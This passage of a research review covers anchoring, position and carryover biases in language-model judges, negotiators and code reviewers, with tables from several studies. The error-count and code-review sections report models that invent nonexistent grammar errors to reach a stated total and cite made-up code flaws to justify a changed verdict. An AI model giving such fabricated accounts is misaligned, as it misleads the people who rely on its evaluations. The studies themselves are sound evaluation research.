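A judge that starts near 5 has more room to move down than up, which could produce a drop without any anchoring. To check this, the team looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text in which the average score without a history was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the upper limit of the scale doesn't fully explain the drop.

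The judges may have given lower scores because seeing any record of a past evaluation made them stricter, rather than because they were drawn towards the earlier number. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, and most were well below what the judges would have given, so either effect would produce the same drop. Only a test with earlier scores above the judge's own could separate the two.

The scores were uninformative, but the judges could not have detected this because the prompt presented them as genuine evaluations. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern whether evaluations stay independent, and do not show that models knowingly follow random values. But the prompt called the text a revision, so a reader would assume the earlier score belonged to an earlier draft. A low score for a draft is weak evidence about the improved version, and a careful judge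 should give it less than equal weight.

#### What the size of the shift reveals

Suppose a judge would give a text 4.2 on its own and trusts the earlier grader as much as itself. After an earlier score of 1.0, it should settle on 2.6, a drop of 1.6 points. After an earlier score of 3.9, it should settle on 4.05, a drop of 0.15.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on the piece of creative writing described earlier, where it reacted to the presence of the history but hardly to the value of the score. Averaging cannot produce this pattern, but a cruder inference could, namely that a text that has already failed once may not deserve full marks, however badly it failed.

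On a summary that the team tested in the same way, the value of the earlier score did matter. GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.245 without a history and 3.817 on average with one, and its score rose by 0.267 for each additional point in the earlier score. The four earlier scores that the team used (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9) average 2.475, so the averaging formula with a weight of 0.267 predicts a drop of 0.267 × (4.245 − 2.475) = 0.47 points. The actual drop was 0.43, so on this text GPT-4.1 behaved much as if it gave the earlier score about a quarter of the weight.

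These results come from two texts and one model, and the Llama models add little. The smallest Llama model lowered its score for the creative piece by 0.12 points almost regardless of the value, and the other two barely reacted. The explanation that the value works as evidence therefore fits one case well but fails in the other.

#### A warning and a chain of thought

The team also tried two remedies on the summary. In one, they warned the judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision data, explaining that these were only for tracking. In the other, they required the judge to analyse each marking criterion separately before giving a score, a form of chain of thought.

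| Prompt | Score without history | Score with history | Shift | Change per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.43 | 0.267 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.46 | −0.007 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.63 | 0.506 |

With the warning, the value of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the history still lowered the text's score by almost half a point. This remaining drop is the clearest error in the experiment, because the prompt explicitly told the judge to ignore the history, so the shift can't be justified as use of evidence. Chain of thought made the shift larger and almost doubled the influence of the earlier score's value. It also used 18% more tokens than the standard prompt, while the warning used 6% more.

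### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The invented tasks have no correct numerical score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns. Humans had labeled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had been right on 219 and wrong on 222.

GPT-4.1 classified the 222 misjudged messages again. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the old, wrong label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. When the prompt called the message a revision without giving a label, it corrected 23.0%. For the other 219 messages, the team chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier result. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in the prompt for 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly on its own.

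| Prompt | Old errors corrected, without and with the wrong label | Accuracy on the other messages, without and with a wrong label | Correct answers switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6%, 11.3% | 76.3%, 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Chain of thought | 36.9%, 22.5% | 68.0%, 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 29.7%, 22.5% | 74.4%, 74.4% | 4.3% |

The warning worked better here than it had on the summary. On messages the old classifier had got right, a wrong label no longer lowered accuracy on average, and the improvement over the standard prompt was statistically significant. Chain of thought helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the old classifier's errors, with or without the label, but lowered accuracy on the other messages. It is unclear whether it made the model less sensitive to a wrong label on those messages. Neither remedy worked everywhere, so the team's most direct advice is to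 leave irrelevant history out of the prompt.

These figures show what happens when the earlier label is wrong, but not whether GPT-4.1 was unreasonable to trust it. Without the label, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages (48 in one group and 167 in the other), or 49%. The old classifier was right on 50%, so a reviewer who knew both rates would have had good reason to take its label seriously.

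The two models often made the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 repeated the old error on 66% of the misjudged messages even when it could not see the label. Agreement between such similar judges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, which is a reason to give it less weight. To find out whether showing old labels does harm overall, the experimenters would have to show all 441, including the 219 correct ones, and count the gains as well as the losses.

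### Opening prices in negotiations

In a negotiation, the opening price gives the buyer some evidence of what the seller might accept, even though the seller has a motive to inflate it. The buyer also isn't asked for an independent estimate. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this case by having two models negotiate as buyer and seller over 161 products from a collection of online bargaining dialogues. They ran two negotiations per product in each of three conditions, with up to 20 turns in each negotiation.

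In the ordinary condition, neither side received special advice. In the second, the seller's prompt included advice to open above its target price. In the third, the seller received the same advice and the buyer was told about it.

The researchers measured the result by the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its own target price and 0 if it pays the highest price it should accept. They set this maximum 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's and did not reveal it to the models. A negative utility means the buyer paid more than the maximum.

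| Buyer | Seller | Ordinary | High opening price | High opening price, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

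Every buyer did worse when the seller opened high. Information helped, but the four ordinary models recovered only a sixth to a half of what they had lost. This may still be rational, because a buyer that knows the price is inflated doesn't know by how much and can't force the seller to come down.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring, but o1 was less susceptible than GPT-4o only when the buyer knew about the tactic. When the buyer didn't know, o1 lost 0.40 in utility, about as much as GPT-4o. When the buyer knew, o1 lost 0.20 and GPT-4o lost 0.32. QwQ, which its developers built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions and lost nothing when informed. Deliberation seems to help most when the model has a reason to distrust the number.

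The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the opening price, because the advice may have changed how the seller bargained throughout. In one example, an apartment seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. Without the advice, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150. With the advice, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450. The final price rose by $300, although the opening price rose by only $200. If the buyer had averaged the opening price with its own target, the final price would have risen by only $100, so the seller probably also made smaller concessions.

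The buyer's own report would not have revealed the loss either. After each negotiation, the models filled in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. In 32 of the 50 negotiations that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4o as the buyer gave more favourable answers after the high opening price, despite paying more. The researchers suggest that the larger discount from the opening price looked like a success.

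Pressure can strongly affect a model's price recommendation even when it adds no facts about the product. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) finds that the follow-up question "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its own recommendation and adopt a price suggested to it, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

### Error counts stated as facts

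A prompt may also state the number as fact. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested six models on finding grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English, in each of which an annotator had marked between three and seven errors. One prompt asked whether there were any errors, while others stated that the text contained an exact number of errors, which was either the annotated number, two more or two fewer.

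Switching between the two false counts, which differ by four, changed the number of errors reported by 3.7 for GPT-4o, 3.3 for GPT-5.4, 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These changes correspond to an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94, close to full copying. The change was only 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both Gemini models reported too few errors with every prompt, so Yang does not treat their small response as proof of resistance to anchoring.

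The prompt stated an error count and asked the model to find the errors, rather than asking for an independent count, and Yang acknowledges that the models may simply have followed instructions. That is a weaker defense for the false errors some models reported to reach the total. GPT-4o found one error in a passage with four annotated errors. When the prompt announced six, it repeated that error and added five false ones, including four claims of a space before a punctuation mark where the text had none. The prompt included the passage, so it contained everything needed to reject the extra claims.

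Evaluating a proofreading model by its totals can be misleading if the prompt gives it the correct count. Yang used a score from 0 to 1 that compares only the number of reported errors with the annotated number. If a model reports six errors and the annotator marked four, the score is 0.8, even if none of the six is real. Giving GPT-5.4 the correct count raised this score from 0.58 to 0.99, but a separate measure of whether it had found the annotated errors stayed at 0.20. In a further test, models wrote out corrected versions of 83 passages. Giving them the correct count raised the average counting score by 0.22 but the accuracy of the edits by only 0.04.

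A false low count, however, made the lists more accurate by the measure used. When the count in the prompt was two below the number of errors the annotator had marked, all six models matched the annotated errors better than with no count or the true one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 0.28 without a count to 0.56. The measure penalizes false alarms more than missed errors, so a model scores higher if it drops doubtful claims.

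### Earlier verdicts in code review

Programs that check code for security flaws often pass their results to a language model for review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models respond to such results on 435 C and C++ samples with a known vulnerability and 435 harmless counterparts. In one prompt, they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. In a softer version, they told it that the code had passed, or had not passed, the security checks before merging. The same code appeared with both verdicts, so the verdict carried no information.

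The table shows how many percentage points more often a model flagged code after the unfavourable verdict than after the favourable one. A negative number means the model moved away from the verdict.

| Model | Explicit verdict: vulnerable code flagged | Explicit verdict: harmless code flagged | Softer verdict: vulnerable code flagged | Softer verdict: harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
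| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 40.9 | 44.6 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25.4 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 27.7 | 24.4 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 16.1 |

When the models saw a bad verdict on code, the number of real flaws they found and the number of false alarms they raised increased almost equally. Shahriar and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that a bad verdict is a good reason to look more closely. They argue that a closer look would have found more real flaws without raising more false alarms. Both also rose almost equally when the researchers changed the description of the author or the wording of the task. In each case, the models became more willing to flag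 code but no better at telling which code was vulnerable.

This rules out closer inspection, but not the use of the verdict as evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that some code is vulnerable, which is odds of 2 to 3. If a scanner that flags vulnerable code twice as often as harmless code then flags it, the odds double to 4 to 3, or 57%, and the reviewer changes the answer to "vulnerable". The same calculation applies to harmless code that looks equally suspicious, so false alarms rise too. In practice, a decent scanner would flag vulnerable code more often than harmless code, and the reviewer would gain from using its verdicts. The experiment removed this gain by attaching both verdicts to every piece of code.

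Outside help was also worth using, because the models' own judgments were hardly better than guessing. Half of the samples were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the code that the models flagged was. Verdicts influenced the models' answers more for flaws that require following a program's logic, such as a division by zero, than for those with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. This fits Owusu and Feldman's finding that less certain answers move more, and someone weighing evidence sensibly would show the same tendency.

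The models' explanations are harder to excuse. A reviewer may reasonably trust a scanner but should then cite it, whereas the models often justified a changed verdict with a plausible flaw that wasn't in the code. The researchers examined nine vulnerable samples that GPT 5.2 flagged only when the prompt named a principal security engineer as the author, and found that the model had identified the real flaw in two.

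Movement away from the verdict needs a different explanation. For GPT 5.2, nearly all of this movement came from the word VULNERABLE, which lowered the share of real flaws the model detected by 9 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. The word SAFE changed almost nothing. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the explicit label made the model suspicious, but they did not test this. Suspicion could be reasonable if the scanner were known for false alarms, but nothing in the prompt described it that way.

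Mistral Small 3's results are the hardest to reconcile with any sensible use of evidence. Compared with the neutral prompt, its detection rate for real flaws was 6 points lower when the prompt included an analysis marking the code VULNERABLE, but 12 points higher when the prompt stated that the code "did not pass" the security checks. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and the same reversal appeared in Java and Python code.

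## Position effects when a model compares several items

An answer's position in a prompt is usually not evidence of its quality, as a seller's price or an earlier grader's score may be, because whoever set up the comparison could just as well have listed the answers in a different order. A figure-skating judge may have to score one skater before seeing the next, but a language model has every answer in its prompt before it gives a verdict. If its choice changes when two answers trade places, it has made a mistake in at least one of the two orders.

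### The swap test

The basic test uses two separate calls to the judge, one with answer X first and one with answer Y first. A judge that picks the same answer both times is consistent. One that picks whichever answer comes first in both calls shows primacy, and one that picks whichever comes second shows recency.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). MT-Bench is their set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. To get pairs of very similar answers, they had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice. Three judges then picked a winner from each pair or declared a tie.

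| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This is a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The judges declared a tie whenever two answers were identical, but when the answers differed only slightly, the order in which they appeared determined the verdict.

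Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared different chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Their prompt asked the judge model to score each answer from 1 to 10 and not to let the order affect its judgment.

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
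| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, anyone running this comparison could have made either chatbot win by choosing the order, even though ChatGPT was instructed to ignore it.

GPT-4 favoured the first answer in both studies. ChatGPT favoured the second answer here, although it ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which had favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test. One prompt asked for a choice and the other for a pair of scores, so the direction may depend on the request as well as the model. OpenAI reported similar variation in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). The judge strongly preferred option A or option B even after the options were swapped, and the preferred option depended on the wording and on the feature it was judging.

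### Why close pairs suffer most

A simple model accounts for much of this pattern. It adds a constant bonus or penalty for standing first to the difference in quality as the judge sees it:

logit of the first answer winning = quality gap + position term

The quality gap is positive if the first answer is better and negative if it is worse. Suppose one answer is better by 0.2 and being first adds 0.5 to an answer's logit. If the better answer comes first, its logit is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and it wins 67% of the time. If it comes second, the worse answer's logit is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the worse answer wins 57% of the time and the better one 43%.

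| Quality gap | Better answer first | Better answer second | No position term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 95% |

The position term is the same in both rows, but it reverses the likely winner of the close pair and barely affects the other pair. This fits the finding that GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts in 46.3% of comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT, but in only 5.0% of those between Vicuna and the much weaker Alpaca.

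A raw rate of inconsistency can also mislead. In this model, with a gap of 0.2 and no position term, two randomly sampled verdicts would conflict 50% of the time, and adding the position term of 0.5 raises this only to 52%. The direction of the conflicts is far more informative. Without the term, the judge picks the first answer twice in 25% of pairs and the second answer twice in another 25%. With the term, those figures become 38% and 14%.

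The ratio between those two figures equals e raised to twice the position term, whatever the quality gap, so the ratio alone is enough to estimate the term. GPT-4's 30% and 5% in the MT-Bench test have a ratio of 6, which implies a position term of about 0.9. This estimate is rough because the formula doesn't allow for ties and assumes that the judge samples its verdicts.

At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a position term of 0.5 reverses the verdict on every pair with a gap below 0.5 and on no pair with a larger gap. Wang and colleagues ran their basic tests at this setting. GPT-4's verdicts often conflicted when its scores for the two answers were within one point of each other, and were fairly stable when the scores differed by three points or more.

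### Consistency and direction in 15 judges

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest systematic study of pairwise position bias. It covers more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Each pair contained one answer from a fixed baseline (Vicuna-13B for MT-Bench, a human for DevBench) and one from one of about 40 models.

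They first checked whether the judges' verdicts simply varied at random. They showed each judge the same prompt three times at temperature 1 and recorded the share of the three verdicts that matched the most common one. A judge choosing at random between two answers would score about 0.75 on average. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B all scored 0.95 or more, so randomness explains little of why their verdicts changed when the answers were reordered.

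Two other measures describe the bias. Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. Preference fairness gives the direction, from −1 (always the first answer) to 1 (always the second). The published formula multiplies each type of inconsistent pair by its share of all inconsistent pairs and then rescales the result, but this simplifies to a difference:

preference fairness = (pairs leaning to the second answer − pairs leaning to the first) / all pairs

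If a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs, favors the second answer on 15 and the first on 5, its consistency is 0.80 and its fairness score is 0.10.

| Judge | MT-Bench: consistency | MT-Bench: direction | DevBench: consistency | DevBench: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
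| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second answer on DevBench. Gemini 1.0 Pro favored the second answer on MT-Bench and slightly favored the first on DevBench. Task content may not be the only reason for these differences between benchmarks, because the judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench. The reasoning model o1-mini was about as consistent as GPT-4o.

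Shi and colleagues found that prompt length had very little influence on position bias, while the quality gap between the answers had a strong influence. They measured this gap as the distance of a candidate's win rate from one half and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win, so part of the relation follows from arithmetic. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the win rate must lie between 30% and 70%, and the measured gap cannot be large. The contrast between Alpaca and ChatGPT as Vicuna's opponents is cleaner evidence, because Alpaca was known to be the weaker chatbot without relying on a judge's swapped verdicts.

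### Later tests of paired answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models by having them compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, with 50 calls per question. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the answer counted as first on 21 questions, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 questions, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.458).

The figure of 21 may reflect which model wrote the answer rather than the answer's position. Response A always came from GPT-4o-mini, and Yagubyan acknowledges that this judge may have favoured its own model family's answers. The paper also treats response A as the one shown first, even though it describes the order as random from call to call. The study gives better evidence that the judges were inconsistent, since both departed from their own majority verdict in about 14% of calls, although that figure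 mixes randomness with any effect of the order.

For *LCES*, a method that turns many pairwise comparisons into essay scores, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) used a larger sample of 5,000 essay pairs and showed each pair in both orders. The judges wrote out their reasoning first and could declare a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed with the order for a collection of student essays (ASAP) and for essays by non-native speakers taking an English test (TOEFL11).

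| Judge | English test (TOEFL11) | Student essays (ASAP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 42.8% |

The two OpenAI models were more consistent than the three small open ones, but GPT-4o did not always do better than its smaller version. The rates also depend heavily on the material. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 76.2% of 1,120 answer pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates don't measure which position the models favored, and some of the verdicts would have changed without a swap.

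A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased by the order of the items. Among the 16 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts most reliably (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but was also one of the most position-biased. The model above predicts this for a judge with little randomness and a sizeable position term.

### Position and label

In an ordinary swap test, the first answer is also labelled "Assistant A" or "option 1", so a bias toward the label can look like a bias toward the position. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from zero to 29%. Much of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed.

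*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, November 2026) separated the two effects on a much larger scale. Typed decision models return a choice or a score with probabilities and write no explanation, which makes them cheap and fast. In the study, TypeSafe AI's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider each compared 1,500 pairs of short humorous texts, 1,500 of chatbot replies and 1,500 of summaries.

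Every pair appeared in four arrangements, so that a given text stood first or second and carried the label A or B. The position effect is the average gain in that text's probability from standing first:

position effect = [P(first, A) + P(first, B) − P(second, A) − P(second, B)] / 2

The position effect is calculated with each label weighted equally in both positions, so a preference for the label A or B cancels out. The label effect is calculated the same way, with position and label swapped. In a further test, the researchers stated in the prompt that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, then reversed the figures. The table gives all three effects in percentage points.

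| Model | Task | First instead of second | "B" instead of "A" | 80% instead of 20% endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Humour | −2.3 | 3.9 | 13.5 |
| Jev | Replies | −2.3 | −1.6 | 13.7 |
| Jev | Summaries | −6.1 | −0.5 | 12.7 |
| Clef Flash | Humour | 0.0 | −8.6 | 4.8 |
| Clef Flash | Replies | −0.1 | −4.7 | 4.4 |
| Clef Flash | Summaries | 0.0 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Perplexity Decider | Humour | 4.6 | −1.5 | 27.8 |
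| Perplexity Decider | Replies | −4.4 | −0.4 | 19.1 |
| Perplexity Decider | Summaries | −0.4 | −1.4 | 22.6 |

Jev favoured the second text in all three tasks. Perplexity Decider favoured the first of two jokes but the second of two replies. Clef Flash had practically no position effect, but an ordinary swap test always labels the first text A, so it would have shown Clef Flash favouring the first joke by 8.6 points and the second summary by 8.2 points. Label preferences could also explain some of the reversals in older studies, which did not vary the labels separately from position.

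Endorsements affected the choices more than position did in all nine cases, though for Clef Flash the label mattered slightly more than the endorsement. Reversing the endorsements changed Perplexity Decider's choice of the funnier text on 40.4% of pairs, while repeating an unchanged prompt changed it on only 0.08%. The prompt told the models to judge only the texts, so following the endorsements went against the instructions, even though what most readers like is ordinarily some evidence of what is funny.

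### Longer lists and multiple-choice options

A single swap doesn't cover every possible order when there are more than two items. Four items have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers test a selection. They often use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each item appears in each position exactly once.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models, including Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, using Latin squares to vary the order of the answer options. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the share of questions a model answered correctly in every order tested was between 35.8% and 86.5% of its average accuracy.

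Accuracy fell much more with longer lists. When sorting user requests into categories, OpenAI's API kept 97.8% of its accuracy with 4 categories and 44.2% with 151. On a similar task, the model Intern-Decision 4B kept 96.8% with 4 categories and 7.5% with 60.

These comparisons overstate the effect of length, because the number of orders grows with the number of options. A model with 151 options has to be right 151 times in a row, and one with 4 options only four times. Suppose a model can answer a question but slips with probability s in each order, independently of the others. With K orders, it keeps this share of its average accuracy:

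share kept = (1 − s)^(K − 1)

The exponent is K − 1 because the average accuracy already includes the slips in a single order. A slip rate of 0.74% gives 97.8% for 4 orders and only 33% for 151, even if the longer list is no harder. OpenAI's API did better than 33%, so its fall is not evidence that order matters more in long lists. The same calculation predicts that Intern-Decision 4B would keep 53% with 60 options, but it kept 7.5%, so the longer list probably made this model more sensitive to order. Real slips cluster on difficult questions, which would raise both predicted percentages.

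Errors accumulate when a program uses such a model many times in a row. On web navigation tasks, Mammoth 27B, the most robust of the ten models, kept 88.8% of its average success after one step and 53.8% after five. Five independent steps at 88.8% would give 55%.

The study also weakens the case for the simple formula with one position term per model. Liu and colleagues trained their own small decision model, whose accuracy was 10.4 points lower in the worst order than on average. When they estimated the model's general preference for each position and removed it from the predictions, the loss grew to 12.5 points, partly because the estimates were noisy on small datasets. They conclude that the sensitivity comes mainly from effects specific to each question. If so, the position term would be positive for some questions and negative for others, and a model with no average preference for any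 position could still change many of its answers when the items are reordered.

Shi and colleagues extended their test to lists of three chatbot answers. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 for pairs to 0.68, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline is expected, since a judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but only one in nine lists of three. The direction scores for these lists are hard to interpret because they compare the first answer with both later ones together, so a judge with no preference would appear to favour later answers.

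Position bias also depends on how the prompt asks for a ranking. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking for the whole ranking directly produced the most position bias of the list-based methods tested.

### Score levels and criteria in a rubric

A rubric that describes the scores 1 to 5 is a list of options, so its order can matter even in pointwise judging. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measure which positions in the list a judge favors.

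If a rubric runs from 1 to 5 and most texts are good, even an unbiased judge will often pick the last level, so counting those picks is not enough to show position bias. Xu and colleagues therefore used ten orders for each text, the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of the reverse sequence. Every score appears in every position twice, so a judge that responds only to the text should pick each position 20% of the time. The table shows how often six open-weight models picked the first and last positions when they rated news summaries.

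| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

All six judges received the same prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. Model size does not explain the difference, since the larger GPT-OSS model was nearly unbiased while the larger Gemma model was more biased than the smaller one. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

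These shifts are large enough to affect decisions. When the judges rated several answers to the same question, changing only the order of the score levels changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of the questions.

Averaging a judge's scores over all ten orders balances out its preference for a position. Xu and colleagues compared this with scoring ten times in the normal order. The balanced scores correlated better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for judges with a strong bias, and significantly worse in none. For GPT-OSS-20B on summaries, the correlation rose by 0.083. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement for the judges that benefited.

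Using a variety of orders therefore seems to matter more than balancing them exactly. The judges ran at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt gives almost the same score each time. Different orders produce slightly different scores, and averaging them can reduce error even in a judge with no preferred position.

### Comparison with people

People also favour earlier items in some tasks and later items in others, so a language model that favours one end of a list is humanlike in this broad sense.

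The details fit less well, since Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B favoured opposite ends of the same rubric. Perplexity Decider also favoured one position for jokes and the other for chatbot replies, although it was choosing between two texts in both tests. Forgetting is one of the main explanations for order effects in people, but it doesn't easily explain them in a model whose prompt still contains both texts when it answers. Even so, a model may make more use of some parts of its prompt than others, because of its training or the way it processes text.

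The evidence on people comes mostly from long series of performances or items, while the evidence on models comes from pairs and lists presented all at once. But Wang and colleagues had three people judge the same 80 pairs of chatbot answers as GPT-4. Each person agreed with the majority on only 69% to 76% of the pairs, so many pairs were close enough for order to matter. The annotators saw the answers in random order and judged each pair only once, so the study doesn't show how often swapping the answers would have changed their judgments.

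## Ratings that depend on what was rated before

An item's rating can change even if its position in the prompt stays the same and only the material before it changes. Researchers have found this carryover effect from three sources, and its direction depends on the source.

| What comes before the rating | Direction found so far |
|---|---|
| Better or worse items | Mostly contrast: strong items lower the scores of later ones |
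| The model's own earlier verdicts | Contrast between accept-or-reject verdicts on different items, but assimilation between scores for different qualities of the same text |
| Examples that the user has already labelled or scored | Mostly assimilation to the examples' labels |

When a model rates a batch of items, it is hard to tell whether a later rating is affected by the quality of the earlier items or by the scores the model gave them. The model scores the items one after another, so when it reaches the fifth, its context contains the first four items and their scores, and good items usually get good scores. An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing the earlier scores and keeping the items the same, but neither of the batch experiments described next did this.

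### Documents judged after better or worse ones

Search engine developers need to know how well each document answers a query, and they increasingly use language models to grade the documents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested four then-current models for threshold priming. The models graded short passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing the exact answer). Human assessors had already graded the same passages.

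The team ran 20 trials for each of ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea". In each trial, they drew four or eight passages that the human assessors had graded 2. They put these middling passages after a run of passages graded 0 in one prompt and after a run graded 3 in another, and the model graded the whole batch. The table shows how much higher the middling passages scored after irrelevant passages than after highly relevant ones, averaged over the ten queries, so a positive number means contrast.

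| Model | 4 earlier, 4 middling | 4 earlier, 8 middling | 8 earlier, 8 middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

These are large shifts on a four-level scale. In the longest batches, GPT-4 gave the middling passages an average of 2.06 after irrelevant passages and 1.29 after highly relevant ones. The effect also varied by query. For the query about fleas, GPT-3.5's average fell from 1.84 to 0.61, while a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation produced little contrast in most models.

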